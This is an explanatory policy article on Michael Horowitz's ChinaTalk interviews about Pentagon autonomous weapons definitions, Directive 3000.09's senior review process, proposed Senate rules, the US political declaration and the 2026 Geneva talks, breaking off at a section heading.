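# Michael Horowitz on ChinaTalk: Pentagon AI adoption and autonomous weapons policy

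## The interviews and what "autonomous weapon" means in them

Michael C. Horowitz is an American political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania who studies how armed forces adopt new technology. His book *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) is about why some militaries adopt a new way of fighting while others that know just as much about it do not. From 2022 to 2024 he worked in the US Department of Defense, first as director of its Emerging Capabilities Policy Office and then as deputy assistant secretary for force development and emerging capabilities. He has since returned to Penn and also directs the defense program at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. He has explained his views on AI and weapons at length on ChinaTalk, Jordan Schneider's newsletter and podcast about China, technology and US policy.

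Horowitz led the office that rewrote 3000.09, the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons, for its reissue in January 2023. The audio page for one of the episodes, Schneider's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Anthropic v DoW* (2026), overstates his role by billing him as the official "who wrote 3000.09". Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the original in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, *Defense Primer*), a decade before Horowitz took up his post. On the day of the reissue, Horowitz told reporters that the update was "not a major policy change" (Breaking Defense, 2023), and Human Rights Watch (2023), a critic of the policy, agreed that the new text did not radically alter the old one. He therefore inherited some of the ideas he defends on the podcast.

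His main appearances are these:

- **February 2025, with Shashank Joshi**, defense editor of *The Economist*. Schneider recorded ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* on 26 February and ran it in two parts. The first is about Donald Trump's turn towards Vladimir Putin and Ukraine's chances in the war, the second about AI and the future of warfare.
- **October 2025, with Lauren Kahn**, who had worked with Horowitz at the Pentagon and is now at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The topics ChinaTalk lists include the analogy between AI and nuclear weapons, and the ethics and accuracy of AI in war.
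- **Early March 2026, on a panel** with Emmy Probasco of CSET, Henry Farrell of Johns Hopkins University and Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute. ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD* (2026) dates from four days into the American war with Iran and deals with that campaign and with the Pentagon's quarrel with the AI company Anthropic.
- **5 March 2026, alone.** Schneider, in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, took him through what autonomous weapons are, which law applies to them and where he sees the real dangers. This forty-minute interview is the fullest statement of his position on the podcast.

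### Two definitions, five cases

Horowitz told Schneider that he is "very anchored" on the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon system. The glossary of the Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines it as a weapon that, once activated, "can select and engage targets" without further input from an operator. The definition includes operator-supervised systems, which an operator can override but which need no further input to fire.

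A semi-autonomous weapon system is one meant to engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A specific target group is a discrete set of targets, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. A type of target, such as every tank of a given model, does not qualify.

Neither definition refers to AI. A gun running code from the 1980s and a drone running a neural network belong to the same class if the operator's part is the same. What matters is who selects the target. The department also leaves several things out of the policy's scope, among them mines, cyber capabilities and any system that is not a weapon. (A mine, which goes off under whoever treads on it with no operator present, would otherwise look rather autonomous.)

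Four weapons and one piece of software come up in the March interview. Horowitz calls the Phalanx gun autonomous and the radar-seeking missile semi-autonomous. The definitions in the glossary are enough to classify most of the rest.

| Case | Who picks the target | When | Can anyone intervene afterwards? | Pentagon category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx ship gun in automatic mode | The gun's algorithm | After an operator switches the mode on | Yes, by switching it off | Autonomous, operator-supervised |
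| Radar-seeking missile | The pilot | Before launch | No | Semi-autonomous |
| Loitering munition hunting for tanks | An image classifier on board | During the search, after launch | No | Autonomous |
| Ukrainian drone that loses its link in the last kilometer | The pilot, or the drone's software, depending on the design | Before or after the link fails | Only until the link fails | Semi-autonomous or autonomous |
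| Maven Smart System | Commanders and their staffs, with the software's recommendations | Before anyone assigns a weapon | Yes, a person must act on each recommendation | Not a weapon: decision support |

The Phalanx is a large Gatling gun that protects a ship. When more missiles come in than the crew can handle, an operator turns on the algorithm, and the gun then finds and hits the missiles automatically. Horowitz says about 40 militaries have fielded autonomous systems since the early 1980s. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), adds that the Navy's Aegis and the Army's Patriot can also fire without a human trigger-pull for each shot. These systems are built to react faster than people can, so human supervision is limited. An operator chooses the mode but hardly controls individual shots. The Phalanx is kept in check by its narrow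 task, which is to fire at things flying towards a ship.

The tank-hunting munition searches a much wider area. A soldier launches it towards an area, it turns on its sensor, and a classifier trained on pictures of, say, Russian tanks checks images until it finds a match. Because the soldier has chosen a place and a type of target but no particular tank, the weapon is autonomous under the glossary's rule about types. If the soldier had instead seen one column of tanks and sent the same munition against that column alone, the launch would fit the semi-autonomous description. Because the same hardware can be used either way, the Department of Defense counts a weapon with both modes as autonomous when it decides who must approve it.

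Horowitz's Ukrainian example could be semi-autonomous or autonomous, depending on whether the pilot or the software picks the target. Ukrainian pilots steer one-way attack drones by video link, and Russian jamming kept cutting the link. Some units responded with drones that trail kilometers of fiber-optic cable, others with software that takes over for the last stretch of the flight. If the pilot has already marked a vehicle and the software only steers the drone into it, the software is doing terminal guidance, which the glossary lists as semi-autonomous. But Horowitz also mentions that such a drone may carry a library of targets it is permitted to hit. A drone that loses its pilot and then searches for anything in the library is a short-range autonomous tank-hunter. Nobody can call back either version once the link is lost, so the ability to intervene doesn't distinguish them.

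Ukraine has reportedly used autonomy for more than the last kilometer of flight. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes a swarm of ten drones that killed at least two soldiers near Bakhmut about two years earlier. The drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said that AI had identified the targets and that his side expected everything in the selected area to die. Since people chose the area and software chose the targets within it, the swarm clearly meets the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon.

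Maven, by contrast, is what Horowitz calls an AI decision support system. It combines classified and open sources into one picture for a headquarters and can suggest courses of action, but it does not fire weapons. On the ChinaTalk panel, Probasco called it workflow software with many streams of data and said some of its functions have nothing to do with AI.

### The missile that nobody controls

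The radar-seeking missile is the odd entry in the table because it does not count as autonomous, while the Phalanx, which has an operator standing next to the switch, does. A pilot launches the missile believing that an enemy radar is at a certain place. The missile flies some distance, switches on its seeker, detects a radar and destroys it. Horowitz stresses that no human supervises or controls it at any point after launch.

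The Department of Defense reaches that result through a clause on "fire and forget" and lock-on-after-launch munitions. Such a missile is semi-autonomous if its users rely on tactics and procedures that "maximize the probability" that the seeker's acquisition basket, the region in which it can find a target when it switches on, contains only what the operator selected. The operator chooses the target first, then relies on aim and timing for the missile to hit it. The glossary's wording also supports this result, since it defines an autonomous weapon as one that *can* select targets alone and a semi-autonomous weapon as one *intended* to hit only what a person selected. A homing missile arguably meets both definitions, and the clause classifies it by intention.

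Maximizing a probability does not guarantee the outcome. A second radar may be inside the basket, and the missile may strike it even though no one chose it. Or the missile may find the radar the pilot intended, but that radar may be on the roof of a school or hospital, which is Horowitz's own example. In that case the missile has worked correctly and the error is the pilot's. Preventing that error depends on the pilot's duty to check the target, not on classifying the missile as semi-autonomous.

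The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition that also homes in on radar emissions, shows how small the difference between an autonomous weapon and other weapons can be. According to the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), it can circle for up to nine hours and attack, without supervision, anything emitting within an area and frequency band that an operator set beforehand. The Harpy is autonomous on the glossary's terms because its operator picks a region and a class of emitter, while the pilot with the missile picks a particular radar. Yet the two weapons find their targets in much the same way and differ mainly in what a person knew at launch. If the Harpy flew for only a few seconds and searched only the surroundings of one known radar, it would be equivalent to the missile and no longer count as autonomous, though it would look the same from the outside.

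Definitions based on capability alone reach further. On 4 September 2026, a United Nations group of governmental experts adopted by consensus a description of lethal autonomous weapon systems as a combination of weapons and components "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", resulting in loss of life, without intervention by a human operating the system. Aurel Sari, in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), argues that the word "capable" broadens the scope considerably. He is concerned with networked sensors and software, but the description also fits the radar-seeking missile, which finds an emission after launch, fixes on it and strikes, with no operator able to step in. One could argue that the pilot selected the target, but that is a matter of interpretation, because the UN description has no counterpart to the Pentagon's clause on launch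 procedures. The Phalanx fits the UN description less clearly than the Pentagon's definition because shooting down a missile kills nobody, although a gun that could also hit a crewed aircraft may count as "capable" of causing loss of life.

Horowitz's worry about broad definitions is practical. He told Schneider that it is hard to say what AI should not do in weapons without "inadvertently wrapping in all of these existing weapons", which he thinks have made war less deadly for civilians than the area bombing of the Second World War. That comparison is fair, but it is a reason to permit radar-seeking missiles and only a weak reason to deny that they operate alone. A rule can define autonomous weapons broadly and then exempt those its drafters find acceptable. The Pentagon does this with supervised defensive guns like the Phalanx, which it calls autonomous but exempts from its extra layer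 of approval. A broad treaty definition would threaten radar-seeking missiles only if the treaty had no such exemptions.

### "Fully autonomous weapons"

In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic said that it did not want its models in "fully autonomous weapons". Horowitz did not object to the company's position, but he objected to the phrase because "nobody knows what they mean" and because other people repeat it because of Anthropic's reputation.

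Published usage supports his point. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* uses "fully autonomous" only for weapons with no human anywhere along the kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to destroying it, and concludes that by this definition the drones in Ukraine do not yet qualify. CEPA notes that commentators often cite the Harpy as a fully autonomous weapon, and militaries have had Harpy-class munitions for decades. In *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande write that no one has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone, and in the next sentence call a Russian drone, the V2U, "fully autonomous". When a company promises to stay out of fully autonomous weapons, its customers therefore cannot tell whether it has promised very little or a great deal.

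His remedy is for everyone to use the same few terms: autonomous weapon systems, AI decision support systems, and automation bias (trusting a machine more than its record warrants). That would help, but the Pentagon's terms mislead people too. "Semi-autonomous" suggests that a human stays at the controls, and the example Human Rights Watch gives is a remotely operated armed drone. Few readers would guess that the term also covers a missile nobody can recall. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (July 2026), Tan called for updating the department's definitions because people still cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. Even if everyone agreed on the words, the Phalanx and the tank-hunter would still be in the same category, although most of the public's fear is about only one of them.

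### How autonomous?

Horowitz's more recent writing deals with that last difficulty. On 14 October 2026, he and Kahn published *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* with the Council on Foreign Relations, the think tank where he works. They argue that autonomy is a spectrum, so people should ask how autonomous a weapon is instead of looking for a technical feature that settles whether it is autonomous. They define autonomy as the degree of discretion a weapon has in selecting and engaging targets, and say that where a weapon falls on the spectrum depends on both the technology and how people choose to use it.

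Much of Horowitz and Kahn's evidence is historical. In 1916 the inventor John Hays Hammond Jr. built an "electric dog" that followed light, and he promised that the same principle would guide boats and torpedoes. American bombers in the Second World War flew with the Norden bombsight, which connected optics and a computer to the autopilot. In Vietnam, bombs steered themselves onto bridges that people had chosen. The Patriot missile system and ship guns like the Phalanx followed in the 1980s. By their account, lawmakers who regulate "autonomy" as something new will unintentionally cover a lot of old equipment. Their particular concern is the Senate's draft defense bill for the year, which has dozens of pages of detailed rules on autonomous weapons and military AI.

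They also separate three stages that public debate often confuses. First, leaders decide to start a military operation. Second, commanders and their staffs work out what to attack. Some militaries use AI decision support to find and recommend targets, and people then decide whether to go ahead and pass the targets on. Third, operators use particular weapons against those targets, and these weapons may be autonomous to varying degrees. Maven belongs to the second stage and the tank-hunter to the third. A ban on autonomous weapons would therefore not address objections to a headquarters using AI to draw up target lists.

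Bondar and Mande think the line between the second and third stages is in the wrong place. After a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, CSIS published their proposal for the new definition. They would count as an autonomous weapons system any agent that can pick and attack targets with no further human input, whether it sits inside a munition or is "the software that commands one". They argue that the existing test was always about function, so if software fuses the sensor data, assigns the targets and decides when to strike, the software makes the lethal decision and the drone merely carries it out.

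Bondar and Mande's position is closer to Horowitz and Kahn's than it looks. Bondar and Mande expect software to do all this without an operator "soon", but don't claim that Maven does it now. As long as a person really decides on each target, Maven falls outside their definition as well as Horowitz's. The two sides disagree about what happens when the person stops deciding. Under Bondar and Mande's definition, the software would then become a weapon, and the rules for weapons would apply to it. Horowitz and Kahn's three stages depend on a human decision between the second and the third. If that decision is reduced to a click, the software has in effect selected the target but is still labeled decision support. How much commanders actually decide is a factual question, and Horowitz has his own worries about it.

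### Whether a rule can rest on a degree

It is awkward, but possible, to write laws about something that falls on a spectrum, even though a law must draw a line between what it permits and what it forbids. The law of war's proportionality rule forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage, and "excessive" is a matter of degree. Traffic law deals with speed, which is continuous, by setting a numerical limit and making it an offense to exceed it.

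Words of degree have nevertheless caused problems in the talks on autonomous weapons. Many states want to use "meaningful human control" to distinguish acceptable weapons from unacceptable ones, and an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) attributes much of the deadlock to the adjective. Negotiators are stuck on "meaningful", not on "human" or "control". The Pentagon's standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", is no more exact. It can work inside one department because named officials decide what is appropriate for each weapon, but a treaty among rival states has no such officials unless the states create them.

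The other method is to replace the adjective with quantities, as a speed limit does. The cases above suggest several, such as how long a weapon may search, how large an area it may cover, and whether it may attack people or only equipment. One limit would not be enough. A short flight over a single field, like the swarm's near Bakhmut, could satisfy a strict limit on time and area, yet software still picked out the soldiers who died there. The quantities also cannot be combined into a single measure of autonomy. The Phalanx chooses all of its targets, but only among incoming threats and with an operator supervising, while the radar-seeking missile has almost no choice of target and no supervision. A usable rule would have to limit choice of target and lack of supervision separately.

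Outside inspectors can count missiles, but they would struggle to verify such limits, because a loitering munition's search time and target list are software settings that a user can change the night before an attack. Just before a UN conference in November 2026 that was to decide whether to negotiate a treaty, Castellanos-Jankiewicz called for rules that reach beyond individual human intent. The Pentagon's distinction between the missile and the Harpy depends on that intent, because it is based on what an operator had selected and meant to hit at launch.

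## Directive 3000.09 and the political declaration

Directive 3000.09 is an internal order that sets out how the US armed services must design, test and approve weapons with autonomous functions. The Pentagon can rewrite it without asking Congress. Schneider asked what, besides the directive, keeps humans involved in decisions to use force. Horowitz replied that the directive has nothing to do with that. He said it governs the development and fielding of weapons, while the law of war and separate guidance govern how commanders use them.

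That slightly understates the directive's reach. The Department of Defense includes the "employment" of weapons in the directive's scope, and commanders may use a weapon only in ways consistent with its design, testing and approval. A commander who used an anti-tank munition against another kind of target could therefore violate the directive without violating the law of war.

### What the directive requires

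Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each target. Someone who knows how the weapon behaves can exercise that judgment before launch, by deciding to send it to a certain place against a certain kind of target.

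Other duties make the standard more specific. The operator's display must make clear which actions the person performs and which the system performs. A weapon must complete its engagements within the time and area its commander intended, and if it can't, it must break off or get further input from an operator. Testers must try it under realistic conditions against an adaptive enemy and look for "unanticipated emergent behavior". If the weapon uses AI, they must also confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram its algorithms on new data.

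The directive does not cover mines, cyber capabilities, systems that are not weapons, unarmed platforms, unguided munitions, or munitions that an operator guides by hand, such as wire-guided missiles. A one-way drone that a pilot steers over a fiber-optic cable all the way to the target arguably belongs to that last group. If the makers replace the cable with a radio link and software that takes over when the link fails, the directive covers the drone.

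Autonomous weapons also need senior review, an extra approval by top officials, on top of the ordinary acquisition process. The directive exempts four kinds of weapon from it:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend a staffed base, or a crewed ship, vehicle or aircraft, against sudden or massed attacks, and that select only equipment as targets;
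- operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend deployed drones and uncrewed vessels, again by selecting only equipment;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, for example by jamming it.

Horowitz's usual example of an exemption is defending a base against many simultaneous missile strikes. This falls under the second item, as does the Phalanx gun on a ship. No exemption covers an autonomous weapon that selects people as its targets.

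### A tank-hunter goes through review

Suppose the US Army wants the tank-hunting munition from Horowitz's interview. In this hypothetical program, the munition searches an area ten kilometers across for up to thirty minutes, with no data link, and attacks any tank of one particular model. It needs senior review because it is an autonomous weapon used for attack rather than defense.

The Army can do research and early design work first. The review comes before "formal development", which for smaller programs begins after the preliminary design review. The Army sends its request to the under secretary of defense for policy, for the attention of the director of the Emerging Capabilities Policy Office. Horowitz's old office therefore both led the rewrite and received the requests. A working group from the legal, testing, acquisition, AI and other offices supports the reviewers. Three officials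 must approve: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer.

At this stage the officials judge a design and a set of plans. The time limit matters because a munition without a link can't receive further input. If it finds no tank in thirty minutes, it has to end the search by itself, perhaps by diving into empty ground. The officials must also verify that the design and planned use account for risks to non-targets. For this munition, that would mean checking how the classifier handles a tractor, or a real tank parked beside a clinic. They also need a test plan and a preliminary legal review.

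The Army then builds and tests the munition. A realistic test would include crews who hide their tanks under netting and put out decoys. If the classifier fails on netted tanks, engineers retrain it and the testers repeat the test.

The second approval comes before fielding. The under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the research under secretary, and the other two officials decide again. By then, the Army must have demonstrated that trained soldiers can use the munition with appropriate judgment and that engineers can correct unintended behavior quickly. It must also have a way to monitor changes in data, surroundings and use that could cause failures, and lawyers must have finished their review. Prototypes need this approval too, because the directive counts a prototype as fielded once troops have it for operations.

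Approval covers only the munition that the officials reviewed. If the Army later wants to use it against rocket launchers, or over cities instead of open country, the munition may have to go through both reviews again. That depends on whether the algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from the approved ones, and the directive gives no measure for "substantially". If engineers retrain the software every few weeks, a strict reading would send the munition back to the under secretaries repeatedly, while a loose one would let it become very different from what they approved.

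In cases of "urgent military need", any of the four reviewing officials may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the review. The waiver clause covers the two approvals and their checklists. It does not mention the separate sections that require the services to test their weapons and have lawyers review them, so those duties should still apply under a waiver.

### Why the Pentagon rewrote it

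Horowitz explained the 2023 rewrite to Gregory Allen in an interview that CSIS published as *The State of DOD AI and Autonomy Policy* (2024). He called it "mostly a good governance move". Outsiders who followed the subject suspected that the Pentagon was "maybe building killer robots in the basement". Officials inside the department were confused about what the directive said, and some thought it prohibited all autonomous weapons or those with certain characteristics. Horowitz wanted the new text to make clear what the department allows, and he said that "the directive does not prohibit the development of any systems".

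He is right that no category of weapon is off limits, but reviewers can still reject a particular weapon. The directive's flow chart ends with an instruction not to develop or field a weapon they reject.

There was also a procedural reason for the update. The Department of Defense's *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'* cites the department's duty to reissue directives within set periods. Human Rights Watch gives the period as ten years, and the original directive had turned ten two months before the reissue. The Pentagon had to renew or cancel the directive anyway, and Horowitz's reasons explain how his office used that opportunity.

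The comparison by Human Rights Watch supplies most of the changes in this table.

| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on an engagement | Time | Time, area and other conditions |
| Robustness of the weapon | Procedures to "ensure" it | Measures that give "sufficient confidence" in it |
| Changes to an approved weapon | Less detailed rules | A list of changes that can trigger a new review |
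| Unintended engagement | Force "resulting in damage to" unintended targets | Force "against" unintended targets |
| Loss of control to unauthorized parties | Named among the consequences of failure | Phrase deleted |
| AI | No AI principles | The department's five ethical principles of 2020 |
| Support for reviewers | No standing working group | A working group from across the department |

For the tank-hunting munition, the limit on area and the list of changes matter most. A munition that stopped on time but had left its permitted area would not meet the 2023 design rule, and one with a retrained classifier might need new approval.

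### Too loose or too strict

Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic objected that neither version makes clear what an "appropriate level" of judgment is or who determines it. The first point is correct. The second is weaker for weapons under senior review, because the directive names the officials who must verify that the design allows appropriate judgment. For exempt weapons, the decision is made in the ordinary acquisition process, where it is much harder to tell who made it.

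The two groups also disliked the loss of the word "control", which they prefer because it covers the physical ability to stop a weapon as well as the mental act of judging. At a briefing on 30 January 2023, an unnamed Pentagon official responded that "control" had raised questions about what it meant and how it differed from judgment, and that removing it was cleaner. This is a weak answer, because the department kept "judgment" without defining it either. But elsewhere the directive still requires weapons to be protected against interference by unauthorized parties, so the deletion changed less than it might seem.

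Human Rights Watch feared that the new wording on unintended engagements would cover attacks on the wrong target but not harm to civilians from damage to nearby infrastructure. The official said the aim had been to broaden the definition. The full 2023 definition also includes "unacceptable levels of collateral damage", which addresses much of the concern.

The points about exports and the CIA are harder to answer. The directive leaves foreign sales to the existing approval process, and once another state owns a weapon, the United States no longer has exclusive control over it. The CIA has been actively involved in using armed drones but is not part of the Department of Defense, so the directive does not apply to it. The Pentagon could not fix that by redrafting the directive, which is a good argument for the national law the two groups want.

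Horowitz's general defense in the CSIS interview is that every American weapon must comply with the law of war and that nobody wants weapons to work more than the Pentagon does. He considers an unsafe or unpredictable weapon to be one that doesn't work. This is a strong argument about reliability, but it doesn't address the critics' other objection, that a machine should not select human beings as targets even if it does so accurately. They want such weapons prohibited, while the directive requires only senior review or a waiver.

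Another objection is that the directive's approval process is too demanding, and some of the evidence comes from Horowitz. He told Allen that getting several under secretaries and the vice chairman to approve a weapon twice is "a huge bureaucratic lift". If program managers also believed that the directive banned autonomous weapons, they had a strong reason to drop an autonomous mode before review, and the directive would have stopped weapons that no official had refused.

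The public record is consistent with either complaint. In 2019, seven years after the directive first appeared, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet had to undergo senior review. Human Rights Watch asked an official in 2023 whether any had done so since, but the official would not comment on individual weapons. The absence of known reviews might mean that the process discouraged the services from pursuing such weapons, or that they decided too readily that their weapons didn't need review. The Congressional Research Service offered a simpler explanation: the United States was not known to be developing such weapons. Publishing the number of requests, approvals, refusals and waivers would help show which explanation is right without revealing any weapon's design.

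### The rules in 2026

The president's June memorandum gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update the directive. This section describes the January 2023 procedure, which that update would replace.

Congress is also writing rules on autonomous weapons. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2027, the annual defense policy bill. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the provisions largely track a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the Republican majority accepted into the draft. They would make the senior review a legal requirement, so the Pentagon could no longer abolish it by changing its own policy. But the committee also urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

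Under the draft, "appropriate levels of human judgment" would require weapons to allow human supervision, include a method of intervention or termination, and have fail-safe mechanisms for manual control. Weapons would also have to supply monitoring data to the people in charge and record how they selected targets. The Pentagon would have to keep a repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses.

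Horowitz and Kahn object that such detailed requirements would catch old equipment by accident, and this concern has some basis. The tank-hunter has no link after launch, so nobody can supervise it or take manual control. The directive permits such a weapon if the reviewers approve it, but the Senate's requirements, read literally, might prohibit it and other munitions that nobody can recall after launch. Lawmakers could avoid this by requiring supervision only where a link exists, or by accepting an automatic time limit as a way to terminate an attack. The objection applies much less to the target records and the incident repository, which restrict no weapon and would give reviewers evidence they now lack.

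The draft relies on the Pentagon's office for operational testing to make sure that weapons work against adaptive enemies, but the Arms Control Association notes that the department's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. This funding may matter more than the draft's wording, because a short rule with enough testers to carry it out would probably do more for safety than a long rule without them.

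The draft would also prohibit using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Horowitz told Allen in 2024 that the Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon's main statement of nuclear policy, already committed the department to human involvement in that decision. A statute would be harder for a later administration to drop.

None of this was law by mid-October 2026. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared a bill that the full House had passed with a Senate version that only the committee had approved. The Pentagon has gone ahead with new organizations anyway. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials set the deadlines two months after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed the command. The Senate committee wants a command for robotics and autonomous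 systems.

### The political declaration

In 2023 the United States also launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy to try to spread its approach abroad. The State and Defense Departments developed the declaration, which is not legally binding. Horowitz told CSIS that states endorsing it commit to the law of war, appropriate testing and evaluation, and other good governance measures. It covers military AI in general, including decision support software, which the directive does not cover.

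Allen suggested to Horowitz that the declaration carries the directive's ideas and logic into foreign policy. Horowitz agreed and called it a "through line" in the American commitment to responsible behavior. This seems right for the general principles. Both documents allow states or services to develop autonomous weapons as long as they test them properly and obey the law. But endorsing shared principles doesn't give any official in another country's defense ministry the power to refuse a weapon. And because the declaration isn't a treaty, a government that endorsed it and then fielded a badly tested drone would only be breaking a promise.

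Horowitz said in January 2024 that 51 states, including the United States, had endorsed the political declaration and hoped to hold a plenary meeting in the first half of that year. Russia and China had not joined. He argued that they should, because unpredictable systems raise the risk of miscalculation for everyone. That is a sensible reason for rivals to cooperate, but it doesn't give them a way to check what the others have tested.

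The count of 51 endorsements dates from the administration that launched the declaration and left office in January 2025. A non-binding text depends heavily on its sponsor's interest, so even a long list of endorsements would be weak evidence of the declaration's influence in late 2026.

### The Geneva conference

The declaration also reflects a long-standing American preference for voluntary commitments over new law. In 2021 the United States proposed a code of conduct in the UN talks on autonomous weapons, but Human Rights Watch reports that it won little support. By 2023 more than 70 countries wanted a treaty. Human rights groups want the treaty to ban weapons that select targets without meaningful human control and autonomous weapons that target people, and to regulate other autonomous weapons.

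Those talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified and which works by consensus, so any country can block a decision. The convention's review conference met in Geneva in November 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set that year as the deadline for starting treaty negotiations, and seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed starting them but failed. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that states agreed on 21 November to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, with no commitment to binding rules.

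Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text was weakened. Most states had backed negotiations on a binding protocol. By Friday afternoon this had become a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain, and later an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements. At about two on Saturday morning the text still contained the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and by half past three they were gone, leaving a promise to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

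Løvold, writing in the newsletter of Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty, blames both powers equally in his headline. His own account supports a narrower charge, that Russia refused the decisive words on the last night after the United States had helped weaken the text earlier in the week and at the expert meeting in September. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that one could see the glass as half empty. The agreement keeps the major military powers in the talks but leaves each of them a veto over any outcome in 2028.

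Løvold concludes that states serious about protecting people from these weapons will have to pursue rules outside the convention. They could agree on binding prohibitions there without Russian or American consent, but the treaty would not bind either country unless it joined.

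## Human responsibility and the case of language models

People who fear autonomous weapons usually imagine a machine deciding who may lawfully be killed. Horowitz starts instead with the person who launches it. In the March 2026 interview with Schneider, his argument runs roughly as follows:

1. American law and the law of war make a human answerable for every use of force, whether the weapon is a bow and arrow, a radar-seeking missile or an autonomous drone.
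2. That duty comes from treaties and from the Pentagon's general rules on force, so it doesn't depend on Directive 3000.09.
3. Militaries will reject unreliable weapons, because their own people die when weapons fail.
4. What remains is to find out when an autonomous weapon performs at least as well as existing weapons.

Horowitz attaches a condition to all this, which is that the Pentagon follows the law and its own rules.

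### What a commander has to judge

Horowitz names two legal requirements, distinction and proportionality. Distinction requires commanders to direct attacks only at fighters and military objects. Proportionality forbids excessive civilian harm when they attack a lawful target.

Suppose an officer sees an enemy tank parked against the wall of a village clinic. The tank is a military object, so distinction allows the officer to aim at it. Proportionality then requires the officer to estimate how many patients the blast would kill and how much destroying this tank matters. The officer should hold fire if the tank has broken down and the clinic is full, but the attack is probably lawful if the tank is shelling a town and the clinic is empty.

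Now suppose the officer has seen no tank and sends the tank-hunting munition to search the whole district. The munition's classifier can tell a tank from a tractor, which helps with distinction, but it doesn't count patients. The officer has to judge proportionality before launch, everywhere a tank might turn up. This judgment is easy over empty steppe but close to guesswork over forty villages. The officer is responsible in both cases but knows much less in the second.

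### A death nobody intended

Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that existing law fails in such cases because it treats each attack as the result of one human decision, while in a drone swarm the choice of target results from interactions among many sensors and machines. International criminal law also requires intent, so he thinks a court is unlikely to convict the commander if a jammed weapon kills in a way that nobody foresaw or observed.

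His main example is a Russian drone that killed three Ukrainians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. Its operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a gas station. Experimental AI on a commercial Nvidia chip steered the drone without a link to any human. It failed to clear a building and exploded near sheltering civilians. He writes that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim".

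This example is weaker than he suggests, because people picked the gas station and sent an experimental drone there with no way to recall it. An investigator could examine their decisions before launch by asking whether the tanks were a lawful target, whether anyone checked for civilians nearby, and how the drone had performed around buildings in tests.

Castellanos-Jankiewicz is more convincing about punishment. An officer can neglect a duty without committing a war crime, and prosecutors find carelessness much harder to prove than a deliberate killing. Horowitz's first premise is therefore right about who has the duty, but it doesn't show that anyone will be punished for breaking it. Castellanos-Jankiewicz wants enforceable obligations for states and liability for manufacturers, and Horowitz could accept both without giving up his premise.

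### If leaders ignore the law

Horowitz is right that repealing the directive would leave the treaties in force. But he also relies partly on other Pentagon policy, which a defense secretary can rewrite. On the ChinaTalk panel, Probasco said that American law specifically on autonomous weapons only requires the Pentagon to give notice when it changes the policy. Farrell was nervous about Hegseth's apparent impatience with rules of engagement, the orders governing when troops may fire.

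Schneider pressed the same point in the interview. He described a secretary of war who tells commanders to kill everyone on a boat, with no inspector general left to object, and asked how much a company selling to the Pentagon could rely on legal limits. Horowitz answered that this was "a Pentagon-following-the-law issue". Doubting that the Pentagon would follow the law would be a reason to refuse all business with it, rather than a particular reason to object to autonomous weapons.

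That reply is only partly right. A lawless leader can misuse rifles and missiles as well as autonomous drones. But a leader who gives soldiers an unlawful order depends on them to carry it out, and some may refuse or report it. When an attack requires fewer people, fewer are in a position to refuse or report it. Autonomy therefore makes a lawless leader more dangerous, even if it doesn't cause the lawlessness.

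A company can do business with the Pentagon without trusting it completely. It can sell software for logistics and intelligence, where mistakes are easier to catch, and refuse to supply weapons, where mistakes can kill people. Anthropic tried to do roughly this.

### Whether militaries reject bad weapons

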